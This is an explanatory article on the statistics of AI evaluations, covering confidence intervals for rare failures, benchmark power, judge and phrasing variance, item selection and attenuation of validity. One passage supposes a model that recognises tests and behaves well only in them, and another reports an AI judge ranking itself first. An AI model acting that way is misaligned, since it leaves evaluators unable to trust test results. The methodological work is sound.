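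The first checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts and the second in six of ten. Their Wilson intervals, about 11–60% and 31–83%, overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37, which means that if the nine successes were distributed at random across the 20 attempts, the two checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable. With flat priors, the same data give a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher true success rate. The results favour an improvement but are too few to rule out luck. AISI also had evidence from a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in three of ten attempts and the earlier one had never completed. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, that comparison alone gives p = 0.21.

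Three completions show that the model can carry out this attack, whatever the interval. The number of steps completed is also more informative than a pass or fail. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model in April, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These intervals cover only what would happen if AISI ran the same attack on the same simulated network again, not cyber capability in general. In Miller's formula, n is 1 and K is 10, and a single item gives no information about Var(x). If success rates on different networks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the choice of network alone would contribute a standard error of 29 percentage points. AISI has only two such simulations. To estimate the trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, it instead uses a larger suite of narrower tasks and calculates the uncertainty by resampling both the tasks and the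 runs. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, a difference from real targets that more runs would not reveal.

### No failures observed

Developers often hope for a safety test with no failures at all, and the usual interval is useless there. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

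(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

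The limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the top of a two-sided interval. A run through AdvBench with no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 174. At that rate, a model would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million requests like those in AdvBench.

### Power to detect rare failures

It is harder to show that one model fails less often than another. Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of results for each of eight public test suites to calculate how often a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

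| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

A developer that halved its model's harm rate would fail to show the improvement on AdvBench more than three times out of four. An 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

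This calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied them to every suite, including two that don't measure harmful answers directly. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that models may wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The percentages describe what tests of these sizes could detect and don't rank the suites.

Kaur also treated the two models' results as independent, although in practice both would answer the same prompts. Pairing the results by prompt helps, but AdvBench is still too small to detect the improvement reliably. In the best case, the newer model fixes half of the old failures and adds none. An exact one-sided test then needs at least five fixed prompts to reach significance (0.5⁵ is about 3%), but the expected number on AdvBench is 2.6. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,350 prompts.

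### When a clean result is informative

Some critics have concluded from problems like these that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur replies that this doesn't follow, because a clean result can be strong evidence if failures would otherwise have been common. Her measure is how much likelier a clean result is if the true rate is half of some feared rate:

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, this gives:

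| Feared harm rate (p) | Chance of a clean result at that rate | How many times likelier at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 |

If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, the chance that a run of 299 prompts produces no harmful responses is just under 5%. A clean run of that size is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%. It is very weak evidence against a rate of 0.01%, because a model with that rate would almost always produce a clean run too.

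The boundary depends on how much evidence the evaluator demands. If a clean result must be at least twice as likely at the lower rate as at the feared rate, the feared rate must be above about 1.4/n, or 0.27% for AdvBench. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur uses as a practical ceiling, the boundary is about 0.0014%. She argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

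A regulator could decide how much evidence to require by weighing how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose it considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Kaur calculates that it would need 915 clean prompts for a feared rate of 1%, and about 92,000 for 0.01%.

Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run through AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer, but both results count in the model's favour. The model should produce about five harmful answers at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so a single one also points towards the lower rate. A single harmful answer counts against the model only when the feared rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean run only below about 0.13%. For rare and severe harms, whose rates are well below both figures, one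 harmful answer is much stronger evidence than a clean run.

### The independence assumption

The rule of three and Kaur's boundary both assume that trials are independent. Prompts from the same template break this assumption, which raises the upper limit. If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, with ten prompts each, a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template would raise the limit from 0.57% to about 0.8%. The 0.8% figure comes from a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. Kaur prefers this model to dividing n by the design effect. If prompts from the same template always passed or failed together, the test would amount to 52 trials and the limit would be 5.6%.

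Suppose a model answers 100 prompts ten times each without a failure. If every prompt has the same small chance of failing, the test contains 1,000 trials and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. But if the model always fails on certain kinds of prompt and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the limit for the wider class of prompts is 3%. A result with no failures is consistent with both cases, so 3% is the safer figure to report.

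Human red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, rarely produce independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial by Kaur's count. That trial can still be strong evidence. In a hypothetical case, if a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. If it would break the safe model 85% of the time, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely. To estimate the real rates, an evaluator would have to run the same campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

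Independence would fail most seriously if a model recognised tests and behaved well in all of them. Every safe answer would then have the same cause, so a thousand of them would provide no more evidence about the model's behaviour outside the test than a handful.

### What to publish with a score

A score of 94% could mean 188 refusals out of 200 or 47 out of 50, with Wilson intervals of 90–97% and 84–98% respectively. Miller recommends publishing the number of items, the number of families and the standard error beside every score, and the paired difference with its standard error whenever a report compares two models. Kaur's template for clean results adds the exact count of failures, the number of runs per prompt, the correlation within families and the smallest difference the test could detect, which the evaluator should fix before seeing the results.

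Evaluators should count failures and trials in the same unit. Suppose an evaluator sends 300 prompts five times each and reports that four prompts produced a harmful answer. Readers can work out that 1.3% of prompts failed at least once, but not how often users would get a harmful answer. Each of the four prompts may have failed one to five times, so the rate could be between 0.27% and 1.3% of responses.

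For the refusal test, a usable report could read: "The model refused 188 of 200 prompts (94%), with one run per prompt. The 95% Wilson interval for similar prompts is 90–97%, assuming the prompts are independent. We used one wording of each prompt and one judge, so the interval does not include variation from changing either." If the prompts came from 20 templates, the evaluator would report a standard error clustered by template instead of the Wilson interval.

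Publishing the result of every run on every item, with a label for the item's family, would let readers calculate most of these figures and make paired comparisons with later models. A developer that keeps its prompts secret can still do this by replacing each prompt with a number.

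## Should a testing budget go to more items, runs, phrasings or graders?

An evaluator should usually spend extra money on whichever source of error the test has sampled only once. In many safety tests, that source is the judge or the instructions that every prompt shares. A second run of the same prompts tends to help least.

Miller's formula covers only items and runs, so it can't settle the question. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972, handles any number of sources of error. A G-study (generalizability study) estimates how much each source contributes. A D-study (decision study) then uses those estimates to predict the error of a test with different numbers of items, runs, phrasings or graders.

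### The parts of the error

Suppose two judges grade the same replies from two models and report these refusal rates:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Judge 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Judge 2 is stricter by four points on average. A leads B by four points under Judge 1, but the two tie under Judge 2. The gap would have stayed the same if Judge 2 were equally strict towards both models. Statisticians call this dependence on the judge a model-by-judge interaction, and its variance across many models and judges is one variance component of the scores. Models also interact with phrasings and with items (A handles fraud prompts better and B handles weapons prompts better).

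For a comparison between models that take the same test, the error variance of each score is

V(model × item) / n_i + V(model × phrasing) / n_p + V(model × judge) / n_j + V(residual) / (n_i × n_p × n_j × n_r)

Here n_i, n_p and n_j are the numbers of items, phrasings and judges, and n_r is the number of runs of each item in each phrasing. The last divisor is therefore the total number of gradings.

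The residual holds everything else, such as random variation between runs and in a judge's verdicts. Dividing all of it by the number of gradings is a simplification, because having two judges grade the same reply doesn't average out the chance variation in that reply, and rerunning an item doesn't remove one judge's bias against one model's answers to it.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented refusal test with 100 prompts, one judge and one run. Every prompt begins with the same instructions, and a "phrasing" is one version of those instructions. The sizes below are standard deviations in percentage points.

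| Part | Size | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model × item | 20 | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Model × phrasing | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Model × judge | 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Residual | 30 | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| Total | | | | 38 |

The standard error is √38, or 6.2 points. The judge affects any one verdict much less than the item does, but it contributes four times as much to the error because nothing averages out its effect.

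If a reply costs 4 cents and a grading costs 1 cent, the test costs $5 per model. The evaluator could double any one of the four numbers:

| Design | Error variance | Standard error | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0 | 6.2 | $5 |
| Two runs | 33.5 | 5.8 | $10 |
| 200 items | 31.5 | 5.6 | $10 |
| Two phrasings | 29.0 | 5.4 | $10 |
| Two judges | 25.5 | 5.0 | $6 |

The second judge helps most. It also costs least, because it grades replies that the evaluator has already paid for. With one phrasing and one judge, even an unlimited number of items would leave an error variance of 9 + 16 = 25, a standard error of 5 points. Spending one extra dollar on a second judge achieves nearly the same standard error. The standard error can't fall below 4 points with only one judge, or below 3 points with only one phrasing, however much the evaluator increases the other three numbers.

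An evaluator who has $20 per model and spends it all on items can afford 400 and gets a standard error of 5.3 points. If every judge grades every reply, the best split is 100 items, two phrasings and six judges, which lowers the standard error to 3.5 points.

Different costs can reverse the advice. If human experts did the grading at $5 a reply, a second grader would nearly double the cost of the test. In a hacking test where a program checks the answer, the judge's part of the error disappears and the main shortage is tasks. Suppose such a test has ten tasks, a model-by-item standard deviation of 30 points and a residual standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error is 14.6 points with one run per task, 12.3 with two runs per task and 10.3 with twenty tasks run once each. Adding tasks reduces the error more, but if each takes an expert a week to build, the evaluator may only be able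 to afford reruns. Rerunning the same ten tasks can't reduce the standard error below 9.5 points.

The formula also leaves out anything that moves every model's score equally. Such shifts don't change a ranking, but they matter when comparing one model with a fixed limit, because a judge that is equally strict with every model still shifts that model's score. If judges' general strictness has a standard deviation of 6 points, using one judge adds 36 to the error variance in the first example and raises the standard error from 6.2 to 8.6 points. Differences in the general difficulty of items and phrasings would add more.

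### Measured components

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated these components for tests of general chat quality. The study covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges each scored the replies three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set that Anand built from items on which systems differed widely.

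On MT-Bench, the variance between systems was only 0.044. The table shows the error with 30 items, one judge and one run. The values for the judge and the repeats follow from Anand's other published figures.

| Part | Component | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| System × item | 0.286 | 0.010 |
| System × judge | about 0.029 | 0.029 |
| System × item × judge | 0.267 | 0.009 |
| Repeats | about 0.12 | 0.004 |

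The system-by-judge component is the smallest of the four, yet it makes up more than half of the error. With this design, two systems must differ by 0.63 points on the five-point scale to exceed the usual 95% margin. Using all 80 MT-Bench items lowers this threshold to 0.54, and unlimited items would lower it only to about 0.47. Adding a second judge while keeping 30 items would lower it to about 0.49.

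More items therefore do nothing about the system-by-judge part. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability coefficient approaches

V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

For MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.60, below the conventional standard of 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with 30 items would have taken 25 judges.

The panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge served by a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel, which raises the MT-Bench ceiling to 0.798 and cuts the number of judges needed to five. On the other three sets, one to three judges were enough. Anand says one current judge still can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, but the 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't show whether it can.

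When every grading costs the same, the best split between items and judges makes their contributions to error about equal. On MT-Bench the system-by-item component is roughly ten times the system-by-judge component, so the best design has about ten items for each judge. Anand calculates that the best design has 30 items and four judges for 120 gradings, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080. A single run was best at every budget. The calculation ignores the cost of producing the replies, and including it would favour more judges on expensive agent tasks.

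Changing how judges score replies can help more than adding judges. In a comparison on the same prompts, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two replies instead of giving a score raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986, although that estimate is based on only 11 systems. Pairwise comparison also introduced a bias of 8.6 percentage points towards the reply shown first.

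Extra judges mainly increase agreement among judges. On a set of summaries that human experts had also rated, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The correlation between the judges' and experts' rankings (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Is the judge also the weak point in safety tests?

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* provides the best safety example. It applies the method to 141 replies from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges graded the replies under several wordings of their instructions. Overall differences between judges accounted for 44% of the error variance in the average safety score, differences between items for 21%, and judges' disagreements about particular items for 17%. The overall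 effect of the wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how strongly judges reacted to it accounted for another 12%.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Within the original budget, using fewer items and more judges lowered the standard error by at most 9%. Unlike Anand's study, this one measures the error in the average score. It doesn't estimate whether judges favour particular models, so it can't show how many judges a ranking needs.

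Wording made much more difference in Zhang's HarmBench study, where rewording the judge's instructions changed results about as much as replacing the judge. The two studies used different benchmarks, judges and wordings, so neither result can safely be assumed to hold for a third test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, items accounted for about 80% of the error variance and wording for less than 3%. Adding items was the right choice for that test until no more were available.

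### Judges in rotation

A panel of judges can divide the replies instead of each grading all of them. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the items and hands them to the judges in turn. With 200 prompts and five judges, each judge grades 40 replies, and the test costs the same as with one judge. Some judges may rate the model above the panel's average and others below, but these offsets cancel because every judge has equal weight. The shuffle prevents one judge from getting all the fraud prompts.

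Suppose the evaluator can pay for B gradings on each of n items and has K judges. Let G be the variance between repeated replies to the same item, J the variance of the judges' average offsets and E the residual. Apart from the error due to the choice of items, the variance of the score is:

| Assignment | Variance |
|---|---|
| All K judges grade each reply | (K × G + E) / (nB) |
| One random judge grades each reply | (G + J + E) / (nB) |
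| Judges take turns | (G + E) / (nB) |

Having all K judges grade each reply removes J, but the same budget then covers fewer replies, so G's contribution is K times as large. Rotating the judges across replies also removes J, without reducing the number of replies.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models on MT-Bench. They drew 5,000 subsets from a full set of gradings, each with five gradings per item. When one judge graded everything, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of the subsets. This fell to 33% with judges chosen at random, 27% when all five judges graded each reply, and 20% when the judges rotated. On MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations, the three methods that used several judges always gave the same winner as the full panel.

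Rotation recovers the panel's average, including any bias in it. The same five models served as judges and contestants, and Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first on MT-Bench while the panel ranked it last. A rotating panel gives that judge one fifth of the weight, so a fifth of its favouritism remains. The method also doesn't count the error from choosing these five judges instead of others. For an evaluator who wants a result that would hold with other judges, the model-by-judge variance remains, divided by five.

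The evaluator can rotate phrasings in the same way. In the refusal example, $20 pays for 400 prompts, each with one of six phrasings and one of six judges, assigned so that each judge sees all the phrasings. The standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the best design in which every judge grades every reply. Zhu and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of replies, collecting one reply to each of many items gives lower variance than collecting several replies to each of fewer items.

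### Better items instead of more items

So far each item has counted equally, but some items reveal much more than others. Item response theory measures this with the slope a of the capability formula, called the item's discrimination. In a refusal test, "success" means refusing and "ability" means strictness. If a model has a chance P of passing an item, the information that the item provides about the model's ability is

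a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information about a model that passes it half the time and 0.19 about a model that passes it 95% of the time. An item with a discrimination of 0.5 provides at most 0.06, so one well-chosen item can provide as much information as sixteen weak ones.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to the results of 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at UK AISI. Within each benchmark, discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items. The researchers chose items using three quarters of the language models, then used those items to predict the full scores of the rest.

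They found that the benchmarks measured three main things, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A fixed test of 25 items for each, 75 in all, predicted the full results with 24%, 15% and 3% less error, respectively, than random sets of the same size. In an adaptive test, where software picks each item based on the model's answers so far, about ten items were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another refusal test) and OR-Bench-Hard in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). Its predicted scores had 18% to 34% less error than those from ten random items.

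The advantage over random selection shrank quickly as the number of items grew. With 25 items, adaptive selection reduced the error by 4% to 21%, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 items may not need adaptive selection.

Correlations between benchmarks also affect where new items should come from. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench gave very similar estimates of the models' strictness (correlation 0.89), so running both mostly measures the same thing twice. OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless prompts that look harmful, correlated negatively with both. Averaging it with either one would hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

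A short test predicts the score the full benchmark would give with the same wording and the same judge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one reply per item at temperature 0, so their figures don't measure the error from reruns, rewording or regrading. The money saved by using fewer items could pay for those checks.

### Items chosen for past models

Evaluators use existing models' answers to choose informative items, but a new model may behave differently. If it passes all 25 chosen items, the test can't show how far it exceeds the older models or whether it has new weaknesses elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out models at random, not by release date, so most held-out models were closely related to, or released around the same time as, some of the models used to choose the items. They acknowledge that these items may not stay informative for future models.

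In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the items, using 19 benchmarks. Drawing items at random and fitting a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods became much less accurate on models stronger than those they had learned from. They conclude that benchmark prediction fails "just when it is most needed", on new models of unknown capability.

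*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models, each from earlier models' results and some of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 with one of the new model's scores and 2.6 with ten. Part of that fall is automatic, because the scores already known counted as predictions with no error. The study predicts whole benchmarks, but its advice carries over to items. A few results from the new model help more than data on additional old models. An evaluator who uses a short test on a new model should also run a random sample of the remaining items and compare the result with the short test's prediction.

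### What a pilot must contain

An ordinary safety test, with one run, one phrasing and one judge, can't provide the numbers the formula needs, because the effect of anything the test holds fixed can't be separated from other effects.

| The test has only one | What the evaluator can't tell apart | What the pilot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run | A model's particular weakness on an item, and bad luck | At least two runs of each item |
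| Phrasing | A better model, and one that suits this wording | Several phrasings of the same items |
| Judge | A better model, and one that this judge favours | Several judges on the same replies |
| Model | An item that is hard for everyone, and one that is hard for this model | Several models |

A pilot could run five models on 30 items, with three phrasings of each item and two runs of each phrasing, and have three judges grade every reply. At the prices in the refusal example, the pilot would cost $12.60 per model. It is the only time every judge should grade every reply, because a rotating panel grades each reply once and gives much weaker evidence about which judges favour which models.

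The judges should be different models, preferably from different companies. Anand found that a judge and a copy of it on another provider's servers disagreed at most 5% as much as distinct current models did. The evaluator should also check that the judge produces a new grading for each repeat. In Anand's first attempt, the service that relayed the requests returned stored answers for 99.8% of the repeated gradings, which made the variation between runs look like zero.

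A pilot of this size gives only rough estimates. Five models and three judges provide eight independent comparisons for estimating the model-by-judge variance, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly four times the estimate. Even a rough estimate is often enough to choose between adding judges and adding items. *Hidden Measurement Error* reports that a small pilot led to the same broad advice as a study eight times larger.

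Five models are too few to estimate a reliability coefficient precisely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated one from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. An evaluator with a small pilot should therefore plan for a target standard error, which doesn't require an estimate of how much models differ.

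## Does unreliability put a ceiling on validity?

Random error limits validity when validity means a correlation, such as the one between models' test scores and their behaviour in deployment. The limit is the square root of the reliability coefficient, so a test with a reliability of only 0.40 can still correlate as highly as 0.63 with the behaviour it should predict. Even a perfectly repeatable test can have low validity if it measures the wrong thing. The reliability coefficient also depends on which models are compared, and it is of little use for a decision about a single model.

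### Spearman's formula

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, worked out in 1904 how random error changes a correlation. Take two measures of the same group of models. X is the score on a refusal test, and Y is the share of harmful requests that each model refuses in a sample of real conversations. Each is a true score plus an error:

X = T_X + E_X and Y = T_Y + E_Y

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance:

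cov(X, Y) = cov(T_X, T_Y)

But they do widen the spread of both measures. The reliability of X, written R_X, is the variance of T_X divided by the variance of X, so

SD(X) = SD(T_X) / √R_X

and the same holds for Y. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives Spearman's result:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_X × R_Y)

Neither reliability can exceed 1, so the observed correlation is closer to zero than the true one, an effect called attenuation. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives it in the same way and notes that collecting more observations doesn't remove it. Here the observations are models, so a study with 200 models instead of 20 estimates the attenuated correlation more precisely but doesn't bring that correlation any closer to the true one.

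### Why the limit is a square root

A noisy test reaches its highest possible correlation when it perfectly tracks something measured without error. The true correlation and R_Y are then both 1, so the formula reduces to √R_X. For a test with a reliability of 0.40, the ceiling is 0.63. If the sample of conversations is also noisy, with a reliability of 0.60, the ceiling drops to √(0.40 × 0.60), or 0.49.

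A test can't account for a larger share of the variance in behaviour than its own reliability. Reliability is already a share of variance, but a correlation has to be squared to become one. With a reliability of 0.40, the first ceiling is therefore a correlation of 0.63, because the square of 0.63 is 0.40. People often say that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable, but that would wrongly put the ceiling on the correlation at 0.40.

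The reliability coefficient is also the correlation between two repeats of the same test. Because both repeats contain error and the true score doesn't, each repeat correlates better with the true score than with the other repeat.

A test with a reliability of 0.40 gives different results on most repeats but still carries some information about the models. Stanford AIMS Lab calls reliability necessary for validity, arguing that a procedure that gives a different result every time can't be measuring anything about the model, but that is right only if the results are pure noise.

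### A good test that looks poor

Attenuation matters most when someone checks a safety test against real behaviour. In an invented study of 20 models, the true correlation between refusal in the test and refusal in deployment is 0.80. The test has a reliability of 0.5 and the sample of conversations has a reliability of 0.6. On average, the researchers will observe roughly

0.80 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44

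The squared correlation makes the test appear to account for 19% of the variance in behaviour instead of 64%. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from about zero to 0.74, so the researchers might well conclude that the test predicts nothing.

Much of the shrinkage comes from unreliability in the conversation measure rather than in the test. Raising the test's reliability to 0.8 would raise the expected correlation only to 0.55. If the researchers also read enough conversations to raise the reliability of that measure to 0.9, the expected correlation would reach 0.68. Researchers therefore can't show a safety test's value by comparing it with a small or badly graded sample of real use.

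### Raising the ceiling with more runs

Spearman (1910) and another psychologist, William Brown, independently published a formula for the reliability of an average. If one measurement has a reliability of R, the average of K independent measurements has a reliability of

K × R / (1 + (K − 1) × R)

When R is 0.40, true differences make up 0.40 of the variance and error makes up 0.60. Averaging five runs divides the error variance by five, to 0.12, and leaves the variance from true differences at 0.40. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or 0.77.

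| Independent runs | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few runs. By the same formula, a benchmark made of very noisy items can still rank models well. In a simulation by the Stanford AIMS Lab, a single graded answer had a reliability of about 0.09, and the formula gives 100 such answers a reliability of 0.91.

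The independence assumption matters because reruns of one prompt share its wording, and different models do better with different wordings. If this effect accounts for 0.35 of the variance in the example and luck for the other 0.25, averaging five runs of a single wording reduces only the luck variance, to 0.05. Reliability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.50.

An evaluator who estimated reliability by correlating reruns would not notice this, because the wording has the same effect in every rerun and would look like a real difference between models. The evaluator would put 0.75 into the formula and report a reliability of 0.94 for a test whose reliability across wordings is 0.50.

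### Correcting for attenuation

Spearman's formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(R_X × R_Y). In the refusal study, this turns 0.44 back into 0.80. Spearman argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone happened to measure two things as on the things themselves. He also acknowledged that the formula had met a lot of opposition.

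In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave language models a real student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to fill in six others as that student. Across 272 students, the larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between questionnaires but made the correlations stronger. Noise in the students' answers could have caused this difference by weakening the human correlations. After correcting for this noise, the models' correlations were still 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as the students'.

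That conclusion depends on the reliabilities, which the researchers estimated with Cronbach's alpha. The smallest of these exaggerations would disappear if the real reliabilities were all 16% lower than alpha, and the largest would disappear if they were 28% lower. An earlier study they cite found almost no exaggeration after correction.

The correction changes what researchers conclude about a relationship, but it doesn't improve the test. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, repeats several warnings from a 1996 paper by Paul Muchinsky, including that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and don't suit significance tests. In the refusal study, the correlation is still 0.44 for someone who has only a new model's test score. The corrected correlation of 0.80 suggests that a more reliable version of the test would be worth building.

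Correlated errors cause the most serious failures. The derivation assumed that E_X and E_Y are unrelated, but the same judge might grade both the test replies and the real conversations, and wrongly flag the same models' style in both. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, they add 0.22 to the observed correlation, raising it from 0.44 to 0.66. Dividing by 0.55 then gives 1.21, which is impossible for a correlation. Even if the test and the behaviour were unrelated, the shared errors would produce an observed correlation of 0.22, which the correction would raise to 0.41.

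A poor estimate of reliability causes a similar problem because reliability is in the denominator of the correction. The study of scaffolds in the previous section estimated a reliability of 0.25 from five models, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. If the refusal test's reliability were that uncertain, correcting the observed 0.44 would give 1.13 at the point estimate and 0.60 at the top of the interval. Toward the bottom of the interval, as reliability approached 0, the corrected value would grow without limit.

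The correction also increases sampling error. Dividing the refusal study's interval by 0.55 widens it from 0 to 0.74 to 0 to 1.35, even if the researchers know both reliabilities exactly. When a corrected correlation exceeds 1, Schumacker advises reporting it as 1.0. This avoids an impossible value but can hide a sign of shared errors, so readers should also see the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities.

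### The same test, a different ceiling

The ceiling depends on how much the models differ, a weakness it inherits from the reliability coefficient. In the first section's example, a standard error of 2 points gave a reliability of 0.96 in a mixed group of models and 0.20 among leading ones. The corresponding ceilings are 0.98 and 0.45, although the test was the same.

A narrow group also lowers the true correlation, an effect known as restriction of range. Let r be the true correlation in the mixed group and u the ratio of the narrow group's spread of true scores to the mixed group's. If the relationship between test and behaviour is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the true correlation in the narrow group is

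r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

In the example, the standard deviation of true scores falls from 10 points to 1, so u is 0.1 and a true correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.13. If behaviour were measured perfectly, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.78 in the mixed group and 0.06 among the leading models. A one-point difference in true score predicts the same difference in behaviour in both groups, but true scores vary too little among the leading models to produce a high correlation. The correlation of 0.06 therefore doesn't prove that the test fails on leading models.

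The same problem affects coefficients calculated on answers instead of models. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a judge marked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations of a judge with that error rate, KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected quality and 0.68 when their quality varied widely. A team that required a coefficient of at least 0.6 would therefore reject the judge on the first set of answers and accept it on the second, even though its error rate was the same.

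Two judges can also get similar coefficients despite a large difference in accuracy. A judge with a 10% error rate scored 0.451 on one simulated set, and a judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a more varied set.

On the real answers, the coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and error-free verdicts, partly by coincidence. Independent errors at the judge's rate would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The study recommends also calculating the coefficient on error-free verdicts, where they exist, because the comparison shows how much of the value comes from the answers. It also criticises *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, since reliability also depends on the samples.

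### One model at one threshold

A regulator who asks whether one model refuses at least 80% of harmful requests isn't comparing models, so no correlation is involved. A model that scores 94% with a standard error of 2 points is seven standard errors above the threshold, so it clearly passes even if the test's reliability among similar models is 0.20. With the same standard error, a model that scores 81% is only half a standard error above the threshold, and its result remains uncertain even if the test's reliability across a mixed group is 0.96.

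Precision varies along the scale, so the standard error has to be estimated near the score in question. On a test of 200 independent prompts with one run each, it is at most 1.7 points for a model that refuses 94% of them and at most 3.5 points for one that refuses half, so an average standard error across all the models would be wrong for both.

Coefficients designed for pass marks can mislead as well. The judge study calculated one of these, the dependability index from generalizability theory, for pass marks of four to seven checklist points out of ten. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 90% to 96% of the answers, but the index was between 0.52 and 0.74. For a grader that never made a mistake, the index was between 0.54 and 0.68. The index compares squared distances from the pass mark, so it isn't the probability of a correct decision, even though both run from 0 to 1.

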